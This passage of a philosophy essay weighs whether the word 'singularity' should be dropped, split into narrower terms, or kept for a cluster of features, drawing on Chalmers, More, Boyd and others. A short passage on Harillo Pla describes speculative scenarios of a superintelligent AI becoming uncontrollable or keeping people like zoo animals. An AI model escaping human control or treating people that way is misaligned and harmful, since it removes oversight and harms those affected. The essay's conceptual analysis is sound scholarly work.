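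In *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, Ugar (2025) argues that the subject distracts AI ethicists from present harms such as algorithmic bias and discrimination. Chen makes a similar complaint. Chalmers had already answered this objection when other critics argued that nuclear war and people's dependence on the internet were more pressing. He replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He also argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should think hard about it, which leaves plenty of others to work on other problems.

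His answer is persuasive about the world as a whole, but a small group of ethicists has to choose what to work on. Ugar's advice to them depends partly on his judgement that superintelligence is not feasible in the near future. That is a claim about facts rather than about the meaning of "singularity", so dropping the word would not settle it. Dropping the word would not end the distraction either, because Ugar objects just as much to discussing superintelligence and intelligence explosions.

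The main drawback of dropping the word "singularity" is that we would lose the usual name for the hypothesis that acceleration, superintelligence and a break in history will arrive together. People could still state the hypothesis, but it would take more words. Critics would also find it harder to answer announcements like Altman's, since they can't explain why a claim is false without discussing what it means.

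### Using narrower terms

Another remedy is to keep the ideas and give each its own name. In *Extropic Thoughts*, Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, separates accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon. He asks whether we could have the first without the other two, which is hard to ask if all three are called the singularity.

Separating the concepts also shows which of them a piece of evidence bears on. A reader objected to More that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1 per cent a year) but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7 per cent a year). More agreed that recent decades give little support to a smooth exponential singularity, but pointed out that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend. The figures count against accelerating change in the economy and have almost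 no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion could begin later.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further and uses "singularity" only for the point where a model's curve becomes vertical. It also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "labour explosion", in which more efficient software lets the same chips do the work of ever more researchers. Several recent models describe only the second, because they measure how efficiently AI runs and include no assumption about whether it becomes more intelligent. If both were called a "singularity", a reader could easily miss this difference.

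Narrower terms can also become vague. The same paper uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing nearly all the research to AI doing all of it, whether the gains fizzle out or explode. This breadth is convenient for comparing possibilities, but a company that announced recursive self-improvement in this sense would be telling us very little. Separate names also make it easier to study each idea in isolation and overlook whether one would cause another.

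### Keeping it for a cluster

Some philosophers think that biological species are clusters of features. In *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999), Richard Boyd argued that the members of a species share many features that tend to occur together because of interbreeding, common descent and other causes. No single feature is essential, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger.

If "singularity" works like this, a case need not have every feature on Eden's list, and writers can use the word without agreeing on a strict definition. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, for example, keeps the word while admitting that it has no clear definition. He objects to treating the singularity as either paradise or catastrophe, and suggests that a superintelligent AI might do different things in different places, such as keeping some people like animals in a zoo and treating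 others as honoured ancestors.

His paper also shows how this freedom can lead to inconsistency. He first describes the singularity as a scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable, but then adopts a working definition in which machines or enhanced minds overtake ordinary humans. One of his singularity scenarios is an "enslaved god", a superintelligent AI that people confine and use for their own benefit. It satisfies his working definition but contradicts his first description.

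Boyd's account also requires evidence that the features tend to occur together. Biologists can examine thousands of tigers, but nobody has seen a complete singularity, so the cluster is still a prediction. The closest historical cases, the rise of farming and the rise of industry, combined faster growth with a break in how people lived, but neither involved superintelligence.

If the singularity were treated as a prediction about a cluster of features, people could keep the word for the whole cluster and use narrower terms for its parts. Anyone who announced a singularity would then have to say which features had appeared and which were still missing. Others can check a narrower claim, such as "AI research at one company has doubled its pace", and it doesn't imply that the rest of the cluster will follow.

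The prediction could also fail. Superintelligent machines might arrive without speeding up research, or research might speed up greatly while life remained easy to predict. Either result would be as good a reason to split the singularity into several concepts as mineralogists had to split jade. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that jade, long treated as a single stone, was two minerals. Mineralogists call them jadeite and nephrite, though jewellers still sell both as jade.
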